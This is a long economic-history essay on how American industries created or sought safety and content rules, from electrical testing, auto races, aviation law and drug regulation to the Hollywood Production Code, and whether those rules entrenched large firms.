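Some parts of the electrical industry had few firms in 1894. General Electric had been formed two years earlier by a merger of Edison's company and a large rival, and its main competitor in heavy equipment was Westinghouse. But Merrill's early tests covered arc lamps, sockets, switches and wires, which smaller firms could make. By the early 1920s his inspectors were visiting thousands of factories, though some of these made other goods, such as fire extinguishers. The testing fee was a fixed cost, but evidently a great many manufacturers paid it.

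In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the National Board and came to depend on manufacturers' fees, which gave it a reason to be lenient. Charging for failures as well as passes reduced that incentive, and insurers, who still relied on the results, would have had to pay for lax testing. The laboratory's decisions were contentious, and an official of the National Board worried that the Board would become a party to disputes like those over wire, hose and an acetylene company's products.

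The insurers' money also influenced which dangers the laboratory looked for. Its first official report, in March 1894, found that an asbestos paper was fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did prevent fires, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a danger that fire insurers had no financial reason to investigate.

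### Races as proof that cars worked

Early carmakers had no equivalent laboratory. Buyers around 1900 distrusted cars, and newspapers and automobile clubs held reliability trials and races where the public could see whether the cars held up. Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, treated these events as certification contests and examined whether winning them helped American carmakers stay in business between 1895 and 1912.

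Rao tracked each firm's cumulative victories and found that firms with more of them were less likely to fail. He also expected victories to help start-ups more than companies that had moved into cars from another trade, since nobody yet had reason to trust a start-up. He found no evidence of that, which counts somewhat against the legitimacy explanation.

Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018) rebuilt the data from the same sources and some additional ones in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, and got the same two results. They also found that coming second or third, or just taking part, predicted survival, but they could not tell from the data which of these mattered most.

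| | All 1,176 carmakers | Those that raced |
|---|---|---|
| Typical survival | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| Share that failed in the period | 72% | 35% |

These figures, from Maryland Smith Research's *Early Auto Racing And Firm Survival* (2018), exaggerate what racing did for a firm. A company that closed within months had little chance to enter a race, so long-lived companies were overrepresented among the racers. Counting victories as they accumulate corrects for this, but a more basic problem is that capable firms were more likely both to enter races and to survive. Goldfarb and his colleagues added indirect measures of firms' quality, and the result held. But Rice Business' *Winning Isn't Everything* notes that neither study could control for the quality of the cars or of the firms' management.

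More than a thousand companies made cars over the period, so these contests plainly came before concentration. It is less clear whether they helped the industry grow. Car sales took off in 1906, after a decade of contests, which fits the growth-enabling account, but both studies compare carmakers with one another and can't show what sales would have been without races. The contests were also a weak safety norm, because entry was voluntary and speed races rewarded speed rather than safety. Henry Ford remembered winning races chiefly as good advertising.

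A few firms came to dominate carmaking, but mass production is a much more likely cause than racing. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, and small makers could not match its costs.

### The industries that asked for federal rules

The aviation industry went further and asked for a law. After the First World War, pilots known as barnstormers flew from town to town in surplus military trainers, selling rides. No federal rules covered the aircraft or the pilots, and investors stayed away from a business that the public associated with thrill-seekers. Airlines could not get liability insurance either, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, so there were no insurers to create safety rules as they had for boilers and electrical goods.

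From 1921 a small group of aviation executives and enthusiasts lobbied Congress for regulation. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the government". Van der Linden points out in *Airlines and Air Mail* (2002) that the group wanted operating rules for safety but did not want economic control of their business.

Hoover was not quite right about "only". Mark Aldrich's *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances* (2002) describes how the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote some of the first rules for carrying explosives. The company found them hard to enforce and was under pressure from competitors, so it worked through the American Railway Association for rules that would bind every line, and then for federal regulation, which began in 1908. Public anger can't have been the main reason, because explosives accounted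 for only 132 of more than 120,000 deaths and injuries on the railways in 1907, and the popular press took little interest.

The Pennsylvania's campaign would have raised its rivals' costs, but only towards what it was already paying. A careful firm that doesn't want careless ones to undercut it behaves much like a dominant firm trying to burden its competitors, except that the careful firm was already following the rule before it asked for it.

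The aviation lobby had less success at first. Aircraft manufacturers distrusted one another, and southern members of Congress objected to federal power over the air. Many politicians also suspected an "aviation trust", and in 1924 the House set up a committee to investigate it. The committee rejected the charge and supported Hoover's plan for a civil aviation office in his department.

By then the Air Mail Act of 1925 had made flying profitable by letting private companies carry mail for up to four-fifths of the postage on their routes. The Air Commerce Act followed on 20 May 1926. President Coolidge signed it at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Origins of the FAA* (2012). The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots,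 certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and maintaining navigation aids, as part of a duty to "foster air commerce" (statute reproduced in Eno Center for Transportation, *1926 Air Commerce Act*, 2023).

Taxpayers paid much of the cost. The Post Office had already spent $550,000 on lighting the transcontinental airway. Aircraft operators told Hoover's department that they needed no direct subsidy, but neither they nor Hoover regarded navigation aids as one.

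Certification did not favour the largest manufacturers in any obvious way. The first certificate for an aircraft design went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, in March 1927. The second went to a Boeing mail plane, according to the company's *Cleared for takeoff* (2025). The government had certified 9 designs by the middle of 1927, 47 a year later and 170 by the middle of 1929, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*. The Act clearly did not prevent that growth, though it can't account for all of it, because Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 also set off a boom.

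### How the airlines became concentrated

Airlines consolidated within a few years of the Act, mainly because of how the government awarded mail contracts. Walter Folger Brown, postmaster general under President Hoover, wanted a national network run by a few financially strong companies, and he awarded the contracts primarily to three large holding companies. After a Senate investigation in 1934, President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts and had the army fly the mail, but several accidents forced him to return it to the airlines. New legislation broke up the holding companies and barred airlines from owning any interest in aircraft manufacturers, but van der Linden finds that the airlines Brown had favoured dominated the industry until deregulation almost half a century later.

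Safety did play some part in which airlines succeeded. Before the Commerce Department had any rules, the Post Office required mail contractors to have airworthiness certificates for their pilots and aircraft and to post a bond of at least $10,000. It awarded each route to the lowest "responsible" bidder, and its officials decided who was responsible. They could turn away a small airline because it was unsafe, because it was short of money, or because they preferred a larger one. The Commerce Department had much less room to do this, because it certified pilots and designs and did not limit how many companies could fly.

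## Medicines, 1902 to the 1970s

American vaccine makers obtained a federal safety law a generation before the aviation industry did, and they kept quiet about having wanted it.

### The vaccine makers' licence

The most important new medicine of the 1890s was diphtheria antitoxin, a serum that laboratories drew from the blood of horses injected with diphtheria toxin. City health departments were among the first to make it, and New York began distributing it in January 1895. Companies soon followed, led by Parke-Davis of Detroit and H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, and by 1896 at least five were selling it. Smallpox vaccine was easier to make, and by the mid-1870s local physicians around the country had set up "vaccine farms" where they grew the virus on calves.

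In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving antitoxin from the city's health department. One of the department's horses had developed tetanus a few days after being bled, and the staff distributed the serum without testing it on guinea pigs. In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people caught tetanus after smallpox vaccination and 11 died. Almost all the vaccine there came from Mulford, although the local board of health found no contaminated vaccine and blamed infection of the wounds. The damage spread beyond the producers involved, as the reputation argument would predict. Parents in Chicago refused antitoxin for their children, and diphtheria deaths in the city rose by a third that November.

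Congress passed the Biologics Control Act the following summer. Junod (2002) recounts in *Biologics Centennial* that the medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the law and that Congress did not consult the Public Health Service, the federal agency that would enforce it. The agency's own papers on the drafting have not survived, but circumstantial evidence suggests that the large manufacturers were behind the law. A Congress hostile to business regulation passed it without hearings, floor debate or a recorded vote. The senators who sped it through then blocked a general food and drugs bill, which several industries opposed, until 1906. Weeks after the Act passed, Parke-Davis told the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

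The vaccine manufacturers feared competition from the government. Massachusetts was moving towards making its own smallpox vaccine, and Mulford had already sued several times to stop public production. A federal licence would reassure the public and weaken the case for state laboratories. Firms in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model restrain themselves to avoid a law, whereas the vaccine makers wanted a law because they feared public production more.

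The Act barred anyone from selling vaccines, serums and similar products across state lines without an annual licence. *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration, dates the first regulations to August 1903. Inspectors visited ten plants, recommended six for licences and turned down four, two of which corrected their faults. Several other makers closed rather than face inspection. By 1903 eight American establishments held licences. Nobody seems to have counted the producers beforehand, so the share that left is unknown.

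By early 1904 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was discussing an "antitoxin trust" that had supposedly raised prices to unreasonable levels. The closures and the complaint are consistent with the Act entrenching established producers, but it also addressed a real danger, since earlier federal tests had found vaccines full of bacteria. Contamination fell greatly after the Act, and the severe sore arms that had kept people off work for days or weeks became unusual. Patients lost little when a producer that could not pass inspection closed, except perhaps through higher prices. The Act did not keep governments out of the trade either, and Massachusetts went on to expand its own production.

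The agency had no clear power to refuse a licence to a product that was safe but useless, so its officials read the Act narrowly to limit how many worthless medicines could carry a federal licence number.

### A seal of approval from doctors

Ordinary drugs needed no licence. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of doctors, set up a voluntary safety institution, the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, to judge them. A company that wanted approval had to disclose its product's contents, support its claims and refrain from advertising the drug to the public. The Council's experts, mostly pharmacologists and chemists, reviewed the submissions, and from 1907 the AMA listed the accepted products in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. Companies could also advertise accepted products in the AMA's journal, the best place to reach the doctors who chose the drugs.

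Like the fire insurers who paid for Merrill's laboratory, doctors suffered when a product failed but could not test each one themselves. Manufacturers had less reason to create a testing body, because many of them profited from secret formulas and a trade association would have had to judge its own members.

Doctors also had a commercial interest. Law and Libecap (2006) point out in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that patent medicines, which people bought without a doctor's advice, competed with physicians' services. The ban on advertising to the public protected doctors from this competition as well as protecting patients from quackery. But the Council's requirements mainly burdened sellers of secret remedies, large and small, so this was closer to a profession protecting its trade than to a few large drug companies excluding small ones.

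### Who voted for the 1906 Act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine from interstate trade. Law and Libecap asked whether the law was a response to consumers, a favour to particular producers, or the work of ambitious officials and journalists.

Law and Libecap used the only two recorded Senate votes they could find. In March 1903 senators voted on whether to consider a bill very similar to the eventual Act, which they passed in February 1906 by 63 votes to 4. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how a senator's chance of voting yes varied with the interests in his state. Their measures included the value of the state's patent medicine output, its number of doctors per head, and whether it made straight whiskey or the cheaper blended kind, which the bill would have forced makers to label as a mixture. They measured support for reform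 by dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol in medicines. They also accounted for each senator's party and general ideology.

In 1903 senators from states with a large patent medicine industry and those from blended whiskey states were less likely to vote yes. Coming from a straight whiskey state raised the chance of a yes vote by 42 percentage points. Support for the temperance union had no statistically significant effect. In 1906 the straight whiskey effect was 39 points, and senators from states with more doctors were somewhat more likely to vote yes. Patent medicine and blended whiskey no longer had a significant effect, but support for the temperance union did.

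Between the votes, Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles in *Collier's* magazine exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and Upton Sinclair began publishing *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meat-packing plants. Law and Libecap conclude that this journalism broke a deadlock between producers. That is plausible, but comparing two votes can't separate the effect of the journalism from everything else that changed, including President Roosevelt's pressure on his own party. The whiskey results also depend on at most 14 senators, from the four states that made straight whiskey and the three that made blended.

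The producers who wanted an advantage from the Act mostly did not get one. Harvey Wiley, who ran the federal Bureau of Chemistry and had campaigned for the law, tried to enforce it in favour of straight whiskey and preservative-free foods, but his successors did not. Law and Libecap also found few restrictions on entry, whereas capture theory implies many. Patent medicine sellers also escaped effective control, because a 1912 amendment required the Bureau to prove that a false claim about a cure was fraudulent.

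### Safety review after 1938

Under the 1906 Act companies could still sell a new drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA, which had grown out of the Bureau of Chemistry, could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

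The AMA's Council had not accepted any such product, and the AMA's laboratory identified the poison. But because the Council's seal was voluntary, the Council could not stop companies from selling drugs they had never submitted, or doctors from prescribing them. The seal helped careful doctors choose between products, but it did not protect patients whose doctors were careless.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could sell the drug. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* ("ethical" drugs are those sold on prescription) reports that reviews took seven months on average. By the end of the 1950s companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year, a record. Compulsory safety testing was compatible with this rapid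 growth, though the antibiotics discovered in those years probably contributed far more to it than the Act did.

Temin (1979), in *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that in the 1950s drug companies grew much larger and took over more of the steps between research and sale, but the industry did not become more concentrated. He attributes this partly to the FDA's rules on how companies could market drugs. Patents probably mattered more for market power over individual drugs. In 1948 the US Patent Office granted a patent on the antibiotic streptomycin, and from then on a company that discovered a new antibiotic could hope to keep competitors from selling it.

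### From drug prices to proof that drugs work

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began hearings on drug prices. He believed a few companies controlled the important drugs and overcharged for them, and wanted to make patent holders license their drugs to competitors.

Whether he was right about concentration depended on how one defined the market. *US Ethical Drug Industry*, an account in the activist magazine Science for the People, reports that the industry described itself as one of the least concentrated in America and cited government figures showing 1,325 firms. By the industry's own numbers, the four largest companies had 38 per cent of new prescriptions and the twenty largest had over 75 per cent. The magazine argued that even those figures understated the problem, because a patient who needs an antibiotic can't take a tranquilliser instead, so each type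 of drug is a separate market.

Kefauver's bill would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It had never gone on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking its American distributor for more evidence of safety. The distributor had nevertheless sent samples to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for research. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, without the licensing proposals. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over tests on people and prescription drug advertising.

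Critics have complained ever since that Congress responded to a safety scandal with a rule about effectiveness. Two drug researchers quoted in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argue that even the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the rodent strain that would have revealed the danger was not in common use. This is a fair objection to the effectiveness requirement, but a weaker one to the controls on human testing, since thalidomide samples had reached American patients through a supposed trial.

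The amendments also made the government responsible for judging whether drugs worked, a job the medical profession had given up. The AMA ended its seal of acceptance in 1955, and critics accused it of wanting more advertising from drug makers. In the hearings it opposed giving the job to the FDA, although its own Council had done it for half a century. The AMA sold advertising to the companies whose products it judged, so its seal was vulnerable in a way that Merrill's laboratory, with insurers relying on its results, was not.

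### Fewer new drugs

Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential study of this fall. He assumed that the supply of new drugs adjusts to the expected demand for prescriptions, and compared the number this predicted with the number that appeared. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary in a libertarian magazine, he concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices because drugs faced less competition. He estimated the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

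Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs were ineffective ones by tracking drugs' market shares after launch, which should fall as doctors find out that a drug doesn't work and stop prescribing it. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, reports that by this and other tests, including the opinions of medical experts, Peltzman found that at most about 10 per cent of new drugs before 1962 had been ineffective. The share was about the same afterwards. Applied to the averages above, this would mean that the number of effective new drugs fell from about 38 a year to about 14.

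FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt objected that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany, and suggested that researchers everywhere had temporarily exhausted the existing ideas. Grabowski replied that those countries had also tightened their rules after thalidomide, and that stricter American rules would also discourage research by foreign companies that hoped to sell in the United States. With Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, he compared research spending per new drug in the United States and in Britain, where companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. The cost rose in both countries but more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it.

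The FDA's second objection was that important drugs had continued to appear at a steady rate since the mid-1950s. Whether this is true depends on which drugs count as important, and Grabowski collected four official lists. By the FDA's 1974 count, companies introduced a total of 22 important drugs in 1957–61 and 21 in 1967–71, which supports the claim. By a count made for its parent department in 1971, the average fell from about 15 a year in 1957–61 to about 8 a year in 1967–70. The two lists differ most for 1959, with 4 important drugs in one and 21 in the other. Peltzman's evidence also counts against the FDA. If companies had mainly dropped trivial products after the amendments, the average new drug's share of prescriptions should have risen, but it stayed about the same.

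The case that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is stronger than the case for Peltzman's estimate of the total cost, which required a value for drugs that nobody had developed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent reassessment, argues that such calculations are incomplete unless they count the unsafe and ineffective treatments outside the FDA's control that people use while they wait for an approved one. Counting them would make delay more costly than Peltzman supposed.

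### Large and small companies

Grabowski and Vernon measured how concentration changed over three five-year periods. They weighted each new drug by its sales in its first three full years on the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four most innovative companies' share of new-drug sales | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
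| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all prescription drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The market for prescription drugs as a whole was unconcentrated throughout. The four largest firms made about 26 per cent of sales, so the HHI can't have been much above 700, even if one of them had made nearly all of those sales. Innovation was already moderately concentrated before 1962 and became more so afterwards. Concentration therefore came before the 1962 amendments in new drugs, but not in sales.

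Some of the rise in the four leading innovators' share may be due to the smaller number of new drugs. With 76 instead of 233, a few successful drugs make up more of the total, and the companies that happen to own them look dominant. This is less likely to explain why the four companies with the largest sales doubled their share of new-drug sales, although a couple of very successful drugs could have had a large effect on that figure too.

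The cost of developing a drug also rose, from $1.2 million per new chemical entity in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1973, according to an estimate cited in *Assessing the Impact of Field of Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing*. A company pays most of this before it sells the drug, and a small company has fewer products from which to recover it.

Large companies also had the advantage of operating abroad. Each of the eight leading innovators of 1967–71 had factories in at least eight foreign countries. They could sell a drug in Britain while the FDA was still reviewing it, or test many compounds abroad and repeat the tests in the United States only for the promising ones. In 1960–62, 38 of the 57 American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain had already gone on sale in the United States, compared with only 8 of 28 in 1972–74.

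Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA regulation affected companies of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. He used trends in British companies' research productivity as a control. A shortage of good research ideas should have lowered productivity in both countries, so he attributed the additional American decline to the FDA. Small American companies suffered what he called "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little productivity and apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from the reduced competition than they lost in research.

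Britain is an imperfect control. Its own rules also tightened during the 1960s, and its companies wanted to sell in the United States, so the comparison probably understates the total effect of American regulation. The fixed cost of trials may explain why large companies did better, but later researchers have suggested that regulators treat a company's size as a sign of the quality of its work. If so, size would matter even if trials were cheap.

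Thomas's result fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but it is poor evidence that the largest companies sought the rule for that purpose. The 1962 amendments came out of Kefauver's attack on the large drug companies, which fought his proposals on patents and prices.

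## Film, 1909 to 1968

Film companies wrote their rules mainly to satisfy clergymen, reformers and politicians, who feared that films taught children to admire crime and sexual freedom. Fire was also a danger, because film stock burned easily and many early theatres were converted shops with poor precautions.

The history of film can show who asked for the industry's rules, who paid for them and how concentrated the market was, but not whether the rules worked, because nobody could count moral harm as they counted explosions or poisonings. The most ambitious attempt to measure that harm came from the Payne Fund, a private foundation that spent more than $200,000 on studies of how films affected children. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers* (2012), calls the researchers' conclusions nuanced and somewhat ambiguous. The public mostly learned of them from a sensational 1933 book, whose author claimed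 that films dramatically affected children's character.

### Exhibitors ask for censors

On 24 December 1908 New York's mayor, George McClellan, revoked the licences of all the city's nickelodeons, the cheap storefront theatres that had been spreading since 1905. A news report of the time, Papers Past's *Moving-Picture Mad*, put their number at 550 and said that many clergymen had complained to the mayor about the effect on boys and girls. According to Rosenbloom's *In Defense of the Moving Pictures* (1992), McClellan's grounds were danger and immorality. According to the New York Public Library, the theatre owners, known as exhibitors, blamed the closures on the owners of burlesque and vaudeville houses, who were losing working-class audiences to films.

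The exhibitors went to court, and Variety (1909) reported in January that most of the shows were still running under a court order. A Brooklyn judge held that the mayor could revoke a licence only as the penalty for a specific violation, according to the trade paper The Nickelodeon (1909). The judge in *McKenzie v. McClellan* (1909) recorded that McClellan relied on complaints from the fire department when he revoked three licences in late January. McClellan may have relied on them because a fire hazard was easier to prove than a bad influence.

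New York's theatre law of 1913 covered fire, panic, bad ventilation and immoral practices in the city's 800 picture theatres, according to American City & County's *In our century*. A voluntary board took on the content of the films.

The exhibitors needed such a board because their success in court had not ended the campaign against them. In January 1909 the city banned unaccompanied children under sixteen from their theatres. Frightened exhibitors sought advice from the People's Institute, a community organisation on the Lower East Side. John Collier, who worked there, later testified in the antitrust case against the leading film companies that the Institute advised the exhibitors to form a local voluntary censorship and called together eleven civic bodies to run it (*John Collier, Direct Examination*). The board began work in March 1909, according to testimony to a congressional committee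 in *Motion Picture Commission*. The San Francisco Dramatic Review reported that the exhibitors' association behind it controlled 355 show places.

The board wanted to see films before their release, so it needed the manufacturers' cooperation. In 1908 ten leading companies, including Edison's, had combined their patents on cameras and projectors in the Motion Picture Patents Company. *The Motion Picture Industry* (Bertrand, Evans and Blanchard, 1941), a monograph for an inquiry by members of Congress and federal officials into economic power, describes how this patent pool tried to control the whole business. Eastman Kodak refused to sell raw film to unlicensed producers, and theatres had to pay for the right to use a projector as well as for renting films. The many scattered exhibitors who had asked for the board therefore depended on a few patent holders.

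Both the pool and its independent rivals agreed to submit films. In June 1909 the pool asked the board to inspect every film shown in the United States. The board agreed, provided that the trade paid some or all of the cost. It later became known as the National Board of Censorship.

### The pool pays for its rivals

Collier testified that exhibitors paid the board's expenses for its first three months. The pool then contributed $450 a month, and later $900. For about a year no other company paid anything, although the board was also inspecting independent films. Collier put the trade's total contributions at $25,541 from the pool's members and $3,047.50 from the independents, so 89 per cent came from the pool. The transcript dates these totals to the start of 1911, probably by mistake, because the pool could not have paid so much by then at those monthly rates, and Collier said the independents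 only began to contribute in 1911.

The pool paid for the inspection of its rivals' films, which a company trying to raise their costs would be unlikely to do. The board's rules also gave the pool little control. According to Collier, the people who judged the films were unpaid and could have no financial interest in the business, and any manufacturer could withdraw at any time. The board still prohibited nearly 10 per cent of all films in its first two or three months. Collier had some reason to speak well of the pool because his board relied on its money, but the payments themselves also suggest that the pool was not trying to raise its rivals' costs.

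The pool had a financial interest in the board because it earned money from licensed theatres and lost income when a mayor closed them. Rosenbloom reports that its officers also hoped the board would attract more middle-class customers. Both motives fit a growth-enabling norm. They also fit Olson's argument about collective action, since the pool had enough at stake to pay for the board even though the independents were getting most of the benefit free.

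The pool tried other ways to exclude its rivals, but failed. In 1910 it brought 57 of the 58 film exchanges, which rented films to theatres, into one distribution company. William Fox, who ran the remaining exchange, led the opposition, and by 1912 the pool faced dozens of new producers and distributors. Many of these independents made feature-length films, which the pool refused to distribute. Federal courts dissolved the distribution company in 1915, and in 1917 the Supreme Court ruled that the pool could not require theatres to show only licensed films on patented projectors.

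The board outlasted the pool. By the time Collier testified, all the regular independent producers were submitting their films to the board, though they were still paying only $350 a month, compared with the pool's $900. The board renamed itself the National Board of Review in 1915.

### States censor films anyway

The National Board did not prevent government censorship. Chicago had been censoring films since 1907, and Pennsylvania, Kansas, Ohio and Maryland set up state boards between 1911 and 1916, according to Richard Maltby and Ruth Vasey's history of the industry's trade association at Flinders University Library. Ohio's board could reject a film that the National Board in New York had approved.

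The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, challenged the Ohio law. It objected to the inconvenience and the fee, but Koppes notes that 51 of the 63 pages of its Supreme Court brief were about free speech. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), Justice Joseph McKenna wrote for a unanimous court that showing films was "a business pure and simple", which states could censor as they did other shows. His opinion considered free speech under Ohio's constitution, though later accounts often describe it as a First Amendment ruling. He thought films especially dangerous because men, women and children watched them together.

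After the ruling, companies could resist censorship only by defeating bills through politics or by restraining themselves enough to make such bills seem unnecessary.

### The Hays association

As the pool was collapsing, a new group of companies began buying into every stage of the business. Paramount required theatres to contract in advance for multiple films, a practice called block booking. Twenty-seven large exhibitors responded in 1917 by forming their own distributor, First National, which later started making films. Producers then bought theatres to secure their own outlets. Paramount's corporate predecessor, Famous Players-Lasky, began in 1919 with a stake in a chain of 135 southern theatres. By the early 1920s, Bertrand and colleagues write, a few powerful organisations controlled an industry that had once consisted of many small companies.

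In 1921 the industry's trade association published its "Thirteen Points", a list of rules on film content, but New York passed a censorship law anyway and the association collapsed. In 1922 the large companies replaced it with the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General and organiser of President Harding's election campaign, to run it. Bertrand and colleagues trace the new association to Hollywood scandals, demands for censorship and the cost of constant lawsuits. The Flinders University Library history emphasises antitrust more than the scandals. In August 1921 the Federal Trade Commission had charged Famous Players-Lasky with monopolising first-run exhibition, the first showing of a film in an area. In both accounts, companies that had recently come to dominate the industry created the association to protect themselves from the government.

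When Massachusetts held a referendum on state censorship in 1922, Hays's association spent an estimated $150,000 opposing the measure, and voters rejected it by 563,173 to 208,252. According to Koppes, no state passed a major censorship law after that.

The association was slower to restrain its own members. In 1927 it published a list, the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". A committee under Irving Thalberg, a leading producer, had compiled it from the cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. The association's Hollywood staff could only advise studios to follow the list.

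Sound made advice inadequate, because censors could cut scenes from silent films without much damage, but cutting a talking picture put the sound out of step with the image. Studios therefore wanted to know before filming what censors would accept. In 1930 the association adopted the Production Code, based partly on a draft by Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest. It repeated the earlier prohibitions and added clauses on subjects including adultery, vulgarity and drink. But the companies did not have to submit scripts, and a jury of the studios' own heads of production had the final decision on disputed films.

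### Why the Code faltered after 1930

Weekly attendance fell from an estimated 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933. The companies had borrowed heavily to build and buy theatres, and by 1933 Loew's, the owner of the MGM studio, was the only one of the five largest not losing money. Studios short of cash turned to films about sex and gangsters. Koppes compares them to cartel members who secretly undercut the agreed price, because each studio gained by breaking the common rule while the whole industry bore the resulting public anger.

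The jury could not stop this. A producer who voted against another studio's film knew that the same people might judge his own next, so juries usually sided with the studio that had appealed.

The Flinders University Library history disputes the common view that the Code went unenforced before 1934. From September 1931 studios had to submit their scripts, and the association banned further gangster films. Howard Hughes's *Scarface* was reworked four times before its release in 1932. After Hays persuaded the companies to reaffirm the Code in March 1933, his staff stopped recommending changes and started telling studios what was inadmissible. Maltby and Vasey argue that, with occasional exceptions, films became less salacious over these years and public standards grew stricter. On this evidence, the early Code was weak but not a sham, and enforcement tightened before 1934.

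### How theatres made the Code binding

In June 1934 the association set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic and former press agent. Breen's staff reviewed scripts and finished films, and gave a seal to the films that passed. Member companies agreed to pay a $25,000 fine if they released a film without the seal. The association abolished the producers' jury, so a studio could appeal only to the company heads in New York, who cared more about protecting the industry than about any one film.

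The fine alone would not have been enough to make studios follow the Code. Suppose a film cost $300,000 to make and would earn the studio $400,000 in rentals if it followed the Code, or $500,000 if it broke it. A studio that broke the Code and paid the $25,000 fine would still be $75,000 better off. But if half the rentals came from theatres that refused to show unsealed films, the film that broke the Code would earn only $250,000 and lose $50,000 before the fine. These figures are invented, but half is a reasonable estimate of the share of a film's rentals that came from the largest companies' theatres.

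Five companies, known as the majors, made, distributed and showed films: Paramount, Loew's, Warner Brothers, Twentieth Century-Fox and RKO. Three smaller companies, Columbia, Universal and United Artists, had no theatre chains. The Supreme Court collected figures on the majors' theatres in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), and the other two accounts give similar figures.

| Majors' share of | Share | Source |
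|---|---|---|
| All US theatres, 1940 | 16% | Bertrand and colleagues |
| All theatre seats, about 1940 | About 25% | Bertrand and colleagues |
| First-run theatres in the main distribution cities, 1940 | Over 80% | Bertrand and colleagues |
| Exhibition revenue, heyday of the studios | 50–80% | Koppes |
| Rentals paid to the eight companies, 1945 | 45% | U.S. Supreme Court |

The majors' theatres were few, but they were large, well placed and charged high admission. Films opened there, and success advertised them to smaller theatres, which showed them later at lower prices. A film without the Production Code seal would miss the opening and the publicity, and would then have to find room on independent screens that block booking had already filled with the majors' films.

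Even a major studio could not rely on its own theatres alone. The five majors had largely divided the country between them, with Paramount strongest in the South and Fox in the West. Warner had few theatres in either region, so it needed its competitors' screens to reach audiences there. The fine was meant to deter affiliated theatres from showing a rival's popular film without a seal. Bertrand and colleagues explain that the companies had agreed to pay the $25,000 if an affiliated theatre showed one.

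The Code depended on concentration in first-run theatres and on an agreement among their owners. An HHI based on the number of films produced would have reflected neither. The eight companies together made about 70 per cent of American features. If seven of them had made 10 per cent each, the HHI would have been little more than 700, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Independent producers could submit their films to Breen, but they had no vote on the rules. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledged that few independents had complained, but doubted that an interested group of companies should hold such power over actual or potential competitors. A few small cuts required for a seal could ruin a film's appeal without anyone openly refusing the seal.

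In its 1938 antitrust suit, the government went further, alleging that the majors used the Code to keep out controversial subjects and new approaches that smaller companies might have used to challenge them. Breen's staff had gone well beyond protecting children. They mixed rulings under the Code with advice about offending foreign governments and business interests, and in 1936 MGM dropped a film of Sinclair Lewis's anti-fascist novel *It Can't Happen Here*. Moral harm had no clear boundary, so they could easily extend the same procedure to political controversy. The association limited Breen's jurisdiction in 1939, after the government sued.

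### The Church and the companies

In the traditional account, the industry gave in to the Catholic Church in 1934. A Jesuit had drafted much of the Code, and a Catholic enforced it. That April a committee of bishops announced a Legion of Decency, whose members would pledge to avoid indecent films. Cardinal Dougherty of Philadelphia ordered a boycott of films in his archdiocese, and the boycott cut takings at neighbourhood theatres by 15 to 20 per cent. The Legion's ratings strongly influenced the Code's administrators until the 1950s.

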